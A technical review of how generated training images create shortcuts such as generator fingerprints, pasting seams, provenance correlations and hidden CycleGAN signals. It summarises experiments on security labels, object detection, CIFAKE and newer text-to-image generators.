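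| Genuine training images | VOID training images | Image size | Accuracy on genuine | Accuracy on VOID | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 128 × 128 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Real | Real | Original | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 128 × 128 | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Original | 99% | 63% | 81% |
| Palette | Palette | 128 × 128 | 88% | 73% | 81% |
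| BicycleGAN | Real | 128 × 128 | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Original | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Palette | Real | 128 × 128 | 42% | 96% | 76% |

Balanced accuracy was 91% when all training images were real, 81% to 83% when both classes were generated, and 50% to 76% when one class was generated and the other was real. When the generated images came from BicycleGAN at the original size of 165 × 189 pixels, the classifier assigned 100% of the real test scans (rounded to the nearest percent) to VOID, the class whose training images were real.

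When BicycleGAN generated the training images for both classes, the classifier recognised 99% of real images of genuine labels. Replacing the generated VOID images with real ones should have given it better examples, but accuracy on genuine labels fell to zero. Poor image quality cannot explain this failure, because the generated genuine labels had been good enough before the replacement. The replacement made provenance a perfect predictor of the class, and the classifier almost certainly used it.

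The smaller loss with both classes generated is harder to interpret. The two copies of each generator left visibly different fingerprints, which the classifier could have used to tell the classes apart. But the generated VOID images also had other faults. BicycleGAN never produced a label with the pattern on only a small part of it, although some real scans look like this, and Palette appeared to have memorised some of its training images.

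### What the classifier may have detected

The classifier could have learned the fingerprint or any of several other differences between the generated and real scans. BicycleGAN's images were blurrier than real ones. They may also have contained traces of resizing, because Wimmer and colleagues enlarged the generator's training images to 256 × 256 pixels and shrank its output afterwards. Real scans also have sensor noise that a generator may not reproduce.

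Wimmer and colleagues tried to remove the fingerprint with two methods that other researchers had developed to fool synthetic-image detectors. The mean-spectrum attack subtracts the average spectral difference between generated and real images. The frequency-peaks attack removes isolated peaks from the spectrum. When BicycleGAN generated both classes, balanced accuracy fell from 83% to 81% with the mean-spectrum attack and to 57% with the frequency-peaks attack. With Palette, it fell from 81% to 65% and 56%, respectively.

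Neither method changed the fingerprint much. The mean-spectrum attack reduced the peaks only slightly, and the frequency-peaks attack also altered colour and brightness, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the spectral peaks caused the failure. Removing peaks may also damage useful content, because the VOID pattern is a grid and should produce peaks too. That could explain why accuracy on VOID labels fell from 69% to 14% when Wimmer and colleagues applied the frequency-peaks attack to BicycleGAN's images, but they did not test this explanation.

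Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For Palette with real VOID images, the accuracies of 42% and 96% average to 69%, not the stated 76%. The two classes' standard deviations, 0.00 and 0.01, are also too small to produce the stated 0.05 for their average. After fingerprint removal, the results for one generated and one real class are identical for both generators, including the standard deviations, so at least one set is probably a copying error. These rows also give an average of 62% for the mean-spectrum attack, but the accuracies of 20% and 98% average to 59%.

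The duplicated rows affect the conclusion about fingerprint removal. If they belong to BicycleGAN, the mean-spectrum attack improved balanced accuracy from 56% to 62%, which contradicts the paper's statement that both methods made results worse. The main result does not depend on any of these figures, and the row for BicycleGAN at the original size is consistent.

### Adding generated images to balance a dataset

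Developers also add generated images to balance a dataset, which can make provenance informative in a less obvious way. Suppose a dataset contains mostly landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and a developer generates 90 images each of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

| Background | Bird | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Landbird | 95 | 0 |
| Land | Waterbird | 5 | 90 |
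| Water | Landbird | 5 | 90 |
| Water | Waterbird | 95 | 0 |

Half of the birds on water are now landbirds, so the background alone no longer predicts the class. But all of the generated birds on water are landbirds, compared with 5% of the real ones. A classifier could choose the bird that matches the background in real images and the opposite bird in generated ones. This rule classifies 370 of the 380 training images (97%) correctly without using the bird. On real test images, it would always follow the background and misclassify every landbird on water.

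In this dataset, provenance alone also predicts the class no better than guessing. The classifier has to combine it with the background, and no weighted sum of the two cues can express the rule. A network with nonlinear layers can express it, but the rule should be harder to learn than one that assigns all generated images to the same class.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer prove that adding generated images can never make the label independent of background and provenance together. The reason is that the real images stay the same, so the label still depends on the background within them. Take two labels, y and y′, and two backgrounds, b and b′, and count the real images:

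- M have label y and background b
- N have label y and background b′
- M′ have label y′ and background b
- N′ have label y′ and background b′

The original bias means that M > N and N′ > M′. Now suppose that, after the developer adds generated images, the label is independent of background and provenance. Each label must then have the same share among the real images on either background as in the whole dataset. Call these shares p and p′, and let R and R′ be the numbers of real images on b and b′. Then

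M = pR, M′ = p′R, N = pR′, N′ = p′R′

and therefore MN′ = pp′RR′ = NM′. But M > N and N′ > M′ imply MN′ > NM′, which is a contradiction. In the bird example, MN′ is 95 × 95 = 9,025 and NM′ is 5 × 5 = 25. Generated images change p and p′ but none of the four counts.

The theorem proves that a usable correlation exists, but not that a model uses it. The proof doesn't depend on what the added images look like, so it would also hold for new photographs from the same camera. The correlation matters only if the network can tell where an image came from and can learn the combined rule more easily than the bird's appearance. The theorem covers only adding images, so a developer could still break the correlation by discarding real images from the large groups or giving more weight to real images in the small ones.

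### Whether separate training stages isolate the fingerprint

Qraitem and colleagues propose a method called From Fake to Real. It first trains a classifier on generated images, with equal numbers in every group, then fine-tunes it on real images. Each stage uses only real or only generated images, so the difference between them cannot help the classifier predict the label in either stage.

They compared it with two ways of mixing the data. Uniform balancing fills the small groups, as in the bird example. Additive balancing adds the same number of generated images to every group and leaves the real images unbalanced. All three methods used equal numbers of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background (or other biased attribute) where the classifier does worst.

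The table shows results for three tasks. In SpuCo Animals, the classifier recognises kinds of dogs and birds whose backgrounds are biased. In UTK-Face, it predicts gender from faces with a biased age distribution, and in CelebA-HQ, it recognises smiling when gender is the biased attribute. The first two columns are averages over several strengths of bias with a ResNet-50, and the last is for a vision transformer.

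| Training | SpuCo Animals | UTK-Face | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform balancing | 59.5% | 36.5% | 64.9% |
| Additive balancing | 48.9% | 40.2% | 60.1% |
| From Fake to Real | 72.6% | 56.2% | 82.8% |

These gains are large, but they may not come entirely from changing the usefulness of provenance, because separating the stages also means that training ends on real images. When Qraitem and colleagues reversed the stages on SpuCo Animals, the sources were still separate, but worst-group accuracy was only 59.6%, almost the same as with uniform balancing. Average accuracy over all groups was 82.8%, compared with 75.6% for uniform balancing, so separation may still have helped overall. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the reversed version overfitted to the generated images.

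Pretraining on generated images also helps when the images are not balanced. On CelebA-HQ, a ResNet-50 trained only on real images had a worst-group accuracy of 58.9%. Pretraining on generated images with the same gender bias as the real ones raised the accuracy to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced generated images raised it to 82.3%. Nearly half of the improvement came without balancing the generated images.

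Qraitem and colleagues also made the generated faces for UTK-Face easier to tell from real ones by heavily pixelating them, blurring them and adding noise. If provenance were the main problem with mixed training, this should have harmed it much more than separate training. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with uniform balancing and 7.3 with additive balancing, which both mix real and generated images, and by 5.6 with From Fake to Real, which trains on them separately. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 4 to 13 points. The result does not rule out reliance on provenance, because the networks may already have been able to recognise the original generated images easily.

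Methods that correct for bias during mixed training, for example by showing small groups more often, provide stronger evidence for the role of provenance. Qraitem and colleagues applied such methods to groups defined by both the biased attribute and provenance. With additive balancing, worst-group accuracy averaged over the three datasets rose from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% for From Fake to Real without such a correction. But the correction also reduces the original bias among the real images, and the published averages do not separate this effect from that of correcting for provenance.

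Even if provenance explains the remaining difference, the classifiers may be using a cue other than the fingerprint. Heat maps of the classifiers with mixed training highlighted visible errors in generated images, including a dog with three toes instead of four. Heat maps are weak evidence of what a model uses, but these errors show that generated images contain other cues to their source. A more direct test, which Qraitem and colleagues did not try, would pass the real photographs through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder before mixing them with the generated images, so that both sources share much of the decoder's fingerprint. If mixed training then improved much more than separate training did, that would suggest that the fingerprint had caused part of the difference.

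### One real class among nine generated ones

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, reversed the usual arrangement by using real images for only one class. They used CIFAKE, which contains 60,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained three kinds of network on the generated images alone and tested them on 10,000 real ones. Frogs were the hardest class, so the team replaced the generated frogs with real ones and retrained the networks.

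The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points. Recall is the share of real frogs that the classifier recognised, and precision is the share of its frog predictions that were correct.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for frogs | +92 | +91 | +66 |
| Precision for frogs | −52 | −42 | −69 |
| Average recall over all ten classes | −8 | −5 | −9 |

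Recall fell in each of the other nine classes for all three networks, by as much as 35 points. One would expect this if the networks had partly learned to classify real images as frogs. The published changes imply that the ResNet-50's precision for frogs was at most 48% after the replacement, and its recall at least 92%. The test images included 1,000 frogs, so the network must have classified at least about 1,000 of the 9,000 other images as frogs.

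All classes have the same number of test images, so average recall equals overall accuracy. Replacing a tenth of the generated training images with real ones therefore made the classifiers 5 to 9 points less accurate on real images. Paxton and colleagues also spread the same number of real images evenly, replacing a tenth of the images in every class. Whether an image is real then does not predict its label, and the networks' combined score for precision and recall on frogs improved substantially. With 30% to 40% real images in every class, the results were close to those from training on real images alone.

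The bias towards the real class was weaker than in the security-label experiment. A likely reason is that knowing whether an image was real or generated could separate only frogs from the other classes. The networks still had to learn image content to distinguish the nine generated classes, and what they learned could also help them recognise real images.

Paxton and colleagues attribute the losses to a disturbed balance in learning and did not test for a fingerprint. They did measure other differences between real and generated images that a network could have used. The spread of brightness values differed, and classes with a larger difference tended to lose more accuracy. Generated frogs were also unusually far from real frogs in the features of several pretrained models, so they may not have looked much like the real animals.

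### Uneven additions that improved accuracy

Adding generated images to a single class can still help. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) starts with 100 real cat images and 1,000 real dog images from CIFAR-10 and adds 900 cat images from a diffusion model trained on the same 100. Accuracy on real cats rose from 11.8% to 26.2%, while accuracy on dogs fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. Repeating the 100 real cat images to make 1,000 raised accuracy on cats only to 13.6%.

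Every generated image in this experiment was a cat, so a rule that assigned generated images to cats and real ones to dogs would classify 95% of the training set correctly. The 100 real cats are exceptions to this rule, so the network has to use content to classify them. The genuine class in the security-label experiment had no real images that could have the same effect. The cat-dog classifier still missed about three quarters of the real cats, so it may have relied partly on provenance. The shortage of real cats could also explain many of these errors, because accuracy was even lower without the generated cats.

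Switching to a version of the generator that did not receive the noise level as an input raised accuracy on cats by another 12.6 points. Its fingerprint may have been less harmful, or its images may have been more varied. A check for proximity to training images flagged 23.6% of its images, compared with 47.1% of the diffusion model's, which suggests that the diffusion model copied its training images more often.

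*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) uses DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes. Adding the same number of generated images to each class can leave an even stronger imbalance there than in BloodMNIST, because the rarest class has only 72 of the 6,306 real training images. With one generated image for every real one overall, that class would be 93% generated.

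Adding generated images for rare classes slightly improved accuracy in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which trains a network to recognise medical conditions from faces. In the best of several arrangements, average accuracy per class on real faces rose from 87.2% to 89.2%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 points over three training runs. The differences between arrangements were small compared with the variation between runs. The paired round-trip test could show whether a network with a gain like this also relies on the fingerprint.

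## When only part of an image is generated

An object detector has to find each object as well as name it, so its training labels include a box around every object. If a developer pastes objects into real scenes or generates them there, any local trace of the insertion lies where the boxes are. The detector can then use the trace as a shortcut for finding objects, even if every class has the same share of generated content.

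Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, works in two stages. The first proposes boxes that seem to contain some object, and the second names the object and adjusts the box. A trace around every inserted object would make the first stage easy but would not help with naming, because a cup and a cereal box would have the same kind of border. A detector that relied on the trace might therefore name objects correctly but fail to find them in real photographs.

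### Seams around pasted objects

An early demonstration used cut-and-pasted photographs rather than an image generator. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a Faster R-CNN to detect particular household products, such as one brand of cereal. They made the training images by cutting the products out of photographs and pasting them at random positions into pictures of indoor scenes. They then tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens.

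Pasting leaves a thin seam around each object. Dwibedi and colleagues tried blurring the seam and tried Poisson blending, which smooths the edge and changes the object's lighting. They then made several copies of each scene that differed only in the blending.

Two later studies repeated the comparison. In *DeePaste*, Kassel and Werman (2021) used the same objects, backgrounds and test kitchens, and added a method that erases a strip along each object's border and fills it with an inpainting network. In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) photographed 100 new objects and used three kinds of blur.

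The table gives average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

| Blending in the training images | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 | 24.8 |
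| Gaussian blur | 68.9 | 69.8 | 27.1 |
| Motion blur | – | – | 27.6 |
| Box blur | – | – | 27.5 |
| Poisson | 58.4 | 59.2 | – |
| Inpainted border | – | 73.7 | – |
| Several types on the same scenes | 73.7 | 73.9 | 29.1 |
| Several types plus inpainted border | – | 77.8 | – |

Varying the blending raised scores by about 8 points over no blending in the original study, 9 in the first repetition and 4 in the second. Scores in the second repetition are much lower because its test objects are small and far from the camera. On that repetition's main measure, which also averages over stricter overlaps, the score rose from 16.5 to 19.4.

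This is good causal evidence because the objects, their positions, the backgrounds and the labels stayed the same. A difference in accuracy on real photographs must come from the blending or from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain 8 points, since Kassel and Werman's results for the four original settings were all within a point of the first study's. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the extra copies of each scene are also unlikely to explain the gain, because the detector did best with 5,000 images, the smallest number they tried.

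Mixing blending types has a benefit beyond making seams less visible. In the original study, a mixture scored 72.4 even without repeating the same scenes, better than any single type. It did so even though it included unblended and Poisson-blended objects, which each did worse than Gaussian blur when used alone. A likely reason is that varied seams give the detector no single pattern to learn. Poisson blending also varies the lighting, which could help for other reasons, but the mixture used by Shen and colleagues contained only blurs and plain pasting and still beat each of them separately.

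Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in unlabelled objects, so that a seam no longer guaranteed a labelled box. Average precision rose from 73.7 to 76.2. But real kitchens also contain unlabelled objects, so the pasted ones could have helped even if the detector had ignored the seams.

None of the three studies directly measured how much detectors rely on the seam. One could measure this by cutting a patch of empty worktop out of a real photograph, pasting it back with a visible seam, and counting how often the detector reports an object there.

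All three studies concern pasting seams rather than generator spectra, but the inpainted borders come close to testing for a fingerprint. An image generator fills the strip around each object, so it may leave a fingerprint there. The inpainted border was the best single method, so any such fingerprint did less harm than an ordinary seam. Mixing in the other blending types added another 4.1 points, the same amount that the mixture without inpainting gained over Gaussian blur alone. The gain from mixing would fit a detector that had partly learned to recognise the inpainted border, but Kassel and Werman did not examine the border's frequencies or test whether the detector relied on it.

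### Whole-image and local traces in diffusion edits

A diffusion model can insert an object without an obvious seam. If the model uses a latent decoder, the decoder redraws the whole photograph and leaves its fingerprint outside the edited region too. Some programs then copy the original pixels back outside that region, so the fingerprint remains only on the inserted object and its immediate surroundings. Nebioglu and colleagues point out that common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, already offer this step. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) describes the results as effectively spliced images.

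In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) compared forensic models on the two kinds of edit. Forgery localisers, which mark the altered pixels, could find edits in spliced images but struggled when the decoder had redrawn the whole image. Many localisers look for breaks in compression traces or sensor noise (*TGIF*, 2024), which a fully redrawn image may not have. Synthetic-image detectors could recognise the fully redrawn images but are not designed to locate the edit.

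The local trace also seems harder to learn. Nebioglu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to tell edited photographs from untouched ones. It was 98.4% accurate when the decoder had redrawn the whole picture, but only 75.3% accurate when they restored the original background and retrained the classifier on those images. Most of the edits were small, so the trace usually covered little of the image. An object detector might learn the local trace more easily because its training labels mark where the generated objects are.

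These studies tested forensic models, not object detectors, so we can only infer what an object detector would learn from such images. Suppose a developer uses a latent diffusion model to insert pedestrians into photographs of empty streets.

If the decoder redraws every training image in full, its fingerprint covers the whole of each image, so it doesn't predict whether a pedestrian is present or where. The detector may still do worse on camera images, but only because of ordinary distribution shift.

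Adding untouched photographs changes this, because the fingerprint then indicates that a pedestrian has been added somewhere. Suppose every edited image contains one pedestrian, but only one in ten untouched photographs does. For the same visible evidence, the odds that a given box contains a pedestrian are ten times lower in an untouched photograph. A detector that learned this could give an ambiguous figure a 50% probability of being a pedestrian in an edited image (odds of 1 to 1) but only 9% in an untouched one (odds of 1 to 10). Camera images lack the fingerprint, so the detector would miss pedestrians in them.

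The developer could weaken this link by replacing a patch of road with generated road in images without pedestrians, so that these images also carry the fingerprint. Passing the untouched photographs through the same encoder and decoder would be simpler and have a similar effect. The link would disappear completely only if pedestrians were equally common in images with and without the fingerprint.

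If the software restores the original background, the fingerprint outlines each inserted pedestrian, much as a pasting seam does. The detector could then find all of them by texture alone. Adding untouched photographs with labelled pedestrians would discourage this, because a detector that looks only for the fingerprint would miss every one. Untouched photographs of empty streets would not help, because the same detector would correctly find nothing in them.

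Empty edits would help here too, because a detector that relied on the fingerprint would report pedestrians where there are none. They would play the same role as the unlabelled objects that Dwibedi and colleagues pasted into their scenes. The empty edits would need to match the inserted pedestrians in size and shape, or a person-shaped patch of fingerprint would still predict a person.

Redrawing the whole image may not hide the inserted object completely. The denoiser generates new content only inside the mask, so its own traces could still distinguish the object from its surroundings. Mareen and colleagues found that forgery localisers got better at finding the edits after fine-tuning on fully redrawn images, which suggests that some local difference remains. However, the edits in the fine-tuning images covered objects, and tests on edits in random places showed that the localisers had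 a moderate bias towards objects. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to detect objects instead of traces.

They also found that enlarging images with a generative model greatly weakened the traces that forensic models use. Enlarging every training image this way might make inserted objects harder to distinguish from their surroundings, but the enlarging model could add its own fingerprint to the whole image.

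### Training a model to ignore edited regions

A developer who edits training images can work out which pixels changed and use that information in training. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, did this for image classifiers. They used a generative model to change the backgrounds of animal photographs while keeping the animals, then trained with the loss

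L = L_cls + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²

L_cls is the usual classification loss, and f_y(x) is the network's score for the correct class of image x. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y(x) measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel. The mask M is 1 on the animal and 0 in the edited region, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The second term therefore penalises the network for responding to edited pixels, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers obtained M by comparing each image before and after editing and treating the pixels that had changed most as edited.

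The table gives accuracy on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the background is strongly correlated with the type of bird. iWildCam contains photos of wild animals taken in many places, and CUB contains photos of 200 kinds of bird.

| Training | Waterbirds | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without edited images | 62.2% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| With edited images | 71.4% | 83.5% | 71.7% |
| With edited images and the gradient penalty | 80.7% | 84.4% | 72.0% |

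The gain on Waterbirds suggests that the classifier had been using the edited regions and that this reduced its accuracy. The penalty covers everything in those regions, including water, trees and any visible errors, so the gain does not show that the classifier had been using a generator's fingerprint. A classifier should be able to rely on a fingerprint in all three collections, but the penalty added 9.3 points on Waterbirds and less than one point on each of the others. Background content is therefore more likely than a fingerprint to explain most of the gain.

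The border between animal and background also seems to matter little. When the researchers enlarged the unpenalised area around the animal by 30%, which should cover much of the border, accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 81.8% to 81.2%.

Nagano and colleagues used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, to test whether the mask itself mattered. They measured how well a network trained on these mixtures located birds. The average score rose from 62.3% without the penalty to 65.1% with the correct mask, but fell to 60.5% with a random mask and 61.1% when the penalty covered the whole image. The benefit therefore came from knowing which pixels belonged to which photograph. However, the mixtures contained only real photographs, so the test provides no evidence about fingerprints.

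The penalty on background responses is unlikely to prevent the shortcut that inserted objects create. If only the pedestrian is generated, the penalty directs the detector to the pixels that contain the fingerprint. If a latent decoder redraws the whole image, the fingerprint also covers the target region, where the penalty does not apply.

### Hidden signals in translated images

Image translation can leave a different kind of trace, which encodes the source image. CycleGAN trains two generators together, for example F to turn aerial photographs into maps and G to turn maps back into photographs. The training loss penalises any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)).

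A map cannot show everything in a photograph, so it should be impossible to reconstruct the photograph faithfully from the map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the map-to-photograph generator, G, could still restore details such as black dots on a white roof, even where the map looked plain grey. The photograph-to-map generator, F, had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, high-frequency signal. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* also attributes such signals to translations in which many source images correspond to one output.

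The signal is fragile. When Chu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it did with much stronger noise. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth, low-frequency noise had little effect.

This signal changes with the source image, so it is not a fingerprint. It may be a more dangerous shortcut because it can contain the training label. Suppose a developer uses CycleGAN to turn label masks into images and then trains a network to recover the masks. A copy of the mask hidden in each image would give the network the label of every pixel, even if one generator had made all the training images. Real images would not contain this copy.

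Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, studied this arrangement with microscope images of cell nuclei. In one example, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the reverse generator recovered almost the entire original mask, which contained many nuclei. They also trained CycleGAN with a filter that removed the upper half of the frequencies before the image reached the reverse generator, which could then no longer use a signal hidden there. They generated 1,500 images with each version of CycleGAN, paired them with the masks the reverse generator recovered, and trained a separate segmentation network on these pairs to outline nuclei.

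On real images, the filter raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 68.6% to 74.0%. When an outline had to overlap the correct one more closely to count, the score rose from 43.3% to 67.4%. On a second, more uniform collection, the gains were smaller (2.0 and 8.4 points) and the results varied more between runs.

Utz and colleagues attribute the harm to wrong labels. Without the filter, the recovered masks included nuclei that were not visible in the images. The errors on the first collection support this explanation. Training on such masks should make the segmentation network report more nuclei that aren't there, and at the looser overlap, precision (the share of reported nuclei that were real) was 74.3% without the filter and 94.0% with it. If the network had learned to read the hidden signal, it should have missed more nuclei in real images without the filter, but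 recall at that overlap was slightly higher without it, at 63.7% versus 61.1%. At the stricter overlap, the filter did improve recall, from 40.2% to 55.6%, possibly because the labels then matched the visible outlines better.

Other studies report similar benefits from suppressing the signal. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed a denoising network between the two generators when translating daytime scenes into night scenes. The resulting images were better training data for segmentation than those from an ordinary CycleGAN. In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) found hidden watermarks in the output of a segmentation network they had trained as part of a cycle, and added noise to disrupt them.

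None of these studies shows that a separately trained downstream model decodes the hidden signal. In each case, the network known to decode it is the other network in the cycle, which learned to do so while its partner learned to encode it. A downstream model lacks this joint training, though it could still learn the code from thousands of labelled examples.

Suppressing the signal while CycleGAN is training cannot show whether a downstream model learns to use it, because suppression also changes what the generated images show. A cleaner test would start with finished images and their labels. It would train one downstream model on the unaltered images and another on copies with the signal removed by light noise or JPEG compression, then compare the two models on real images. A second test could compare them on new generated images with and without the signal. If the first model had learned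 to use the signal, removing it should reduce that model's accuracy sharply, and much more than the second model's.

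## When every training image is generated

If one generator makes the whole training set, its fingerprint is much the same for every class and so doesn't predict the label. CycleGAN's hidden signals can contain a label because they change with the source image. Classifiers trained only on images from one generator still tend to do much worse on photographs than classifiers trained on photographs, so something other than a fingerprint shortcut must cause the gap.

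A uniform fingerprint can cause part of the accuracy loss on photographs without being a shortcut. Suppose a linear classifier scores each class as w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the image's features, and the fingerprint shifts the features of every training image by δ. This adds the constant w · δ to the score. Training can compensate by adjusting b, so minimizing the training loss does little to keep w · δ small. A photograph lacks the shift, so its score is off by −w · δ. If this error is −2 for the dog class and 0 for the cat class, the predicted odds of dog against cat fall by a factor of e², or about 7, for every photograph. The classifier would then lean towards predicting cats, and refitting b on a few photographs would correct this.

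Fine texture could also be the cause. Generated images may lack detail that distinguishes real objects, such as the barring on a feather. The classifier then misses a useful cue but does not learn a shortcut. A generator may also draw the texture of one class wrongly but consistently. If all its tabby cats have the same smooth fur, the fur predicts the label in training but fails on real cats. Relying on the fur is a shortcut, but the fur is not a fingerprint because it depends on what the picture shows.

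The fingerprint may also differ slightly between classes. The inpainting study found a stronger trace in cluttered rooms than in portraits, and in the security-label experiment the two copies of each generator left visibly different fingerprints. Another possibility, which has little to do with texture, is that generated images show too narrow a range of things.

### Generated images and the photographs behind them

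*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images that the generator was trained on. Everything the generator can produce derives from this collection, so the comparison tests whether generating images adds anything beyond selecting the relevant originals.

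The researchers started with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned it on either generated or real images for five tasks: recognizing ImageNet classes, textures, aircraft models, cars and flowers. They generated images from varied captions that a language model wrote for each class. For real images, they searched LAION-2B for captions that contained the class name, or for images and captions whose CLIP features were close to those of the class name. From each set, they kept the 30% of images per class that CLIP rated as the best match.

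Generated images helped most with aircraft. Geng and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear probe, which freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on its features, using the benchmark's own photographs. Accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy reached with 15,000 retrieved ones.

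The two matched sets both gave a linear-probe accuracy of about 72%. But when the fine-tuned networks named the aircraft directly, without the extra training on benchmark photographs, the one trained on retrieved images scored 39.5% and the one trained on generated images scored 28.9%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures look enough like aircraft to improve the features but get the identifying details wrong. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated A320s often had the wrong number of engines or wheels.

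Generated images did not beat retrieved ones on any of the five tasks, and on ImageNet, cars and flowers they sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding them to the full set of retrieved aircraft images also gave worse results than the retrieved images alone, whereas the closed-set augmentation study found that adding generated images to real ones helped. Filtering missed some errors. Three obviously wrong pictures of flutes received CLIP scores between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 that was enough to put a retrieved flute in the top 30%.

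### Adding artifacts to real photographs

To separate the effects of artifacts from those of wrong content, Geng and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's artifacts into the retrieved photographs. They added noise to each photograph, up to a strength γ between 0 and 1, and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The generator redraws only fine detail at low strengths, but also redraws larger parts of the scene at high strengths. They repeated this at ten strengths and fine-tuned CLIP on the altered photographs.

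Altering the images lowered accuracy on aircraft at every strength, but on ImageNet, strengths below 0.5 caused no significant loss. Geng and colleagues judged that the alterations began to damage identifying details of aircraft, such as engines and rear wheels, at a strength of about 0.6, while a tabby cat was still recognisable at high strengths. They concluded that artifacts are part of the reason generated images make worse training data, especially for tasks that depend on small details.

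Artifacts do not fully explain why generated images are worse training data. Aircraft photographs altered at a strength of 0.5 were still much better training data than fully generated aircraft images. Even photographs altered at strengths above 0.6 were better, possibly because they kept the original composition.

The experiment also does not fully separate artifacts from lost detail. At any strength, the photograph passes through the encoder and decoder, which add a pattern and discard fine detail. Aircraft models differ in small parts, so lost detail alone could explain why aircraft recognition suffered first. The 0.6 threshold is also a judgement by eye, and images may lose detail that a network uses well before a person notices.

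The text prompt is another complication because it pulls every photograph towards the generator's own version of its class. Geng and colleagues used "a photo of" followed by the class name, since an empty prompt gave incoherent pictures. If the generator's version has the wrong engines, the images contain that error as well as the artifacts, and such errors differ from class to class. A control with no added noise and no prompt would have measured the effect of the encoder and decoder alone. Adamkiewicz and colleagues later ran this control on ImageNet photographs.

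### Newer generators that make worse training data

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, or 100,000 in total, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs of the same classes and on new images from the generator that had made its training set. The table leaves out the faster, distilled versions of the generators and a few others.

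| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
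| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older models, but no later generator matched the one from 2022. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised nearly all new pictures from that generator but only a tenth of the photographs. A test on generated images would therefore have ranked the least useful training set in the table as the best. The paper reports thirteen generators in its introduction and full results table, but fourteen in its conclusion.

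Other tasks showed the same trend. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a segmentation model label the images, then trained object detectors on them. When tested on photographs, detectors trained on photographs reached an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for those trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 for those trained on Qwen-Image images.

Newer generators follow prompts more faithfully, and the ones that scored higher on measures of prompt-following tended to produce worse training data. Longer prompts changed this. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a language model's two- or three-sentence descriptions of each real training image as prompts, accuracy rose, most for generators that had done badly with class names. These captions are a best case because a developer needs the real photographs to produce them.

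### What the texture and frequency tests show

To locate the fault, the same study then trained and tested classifiers on images with some of the information removed. One classifier received only depth maps, which record how far away each part of the scene is and contain no colour or surface texture. Another classified images from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. A third received only the low frequencies, and a fourth only the high frequencies.

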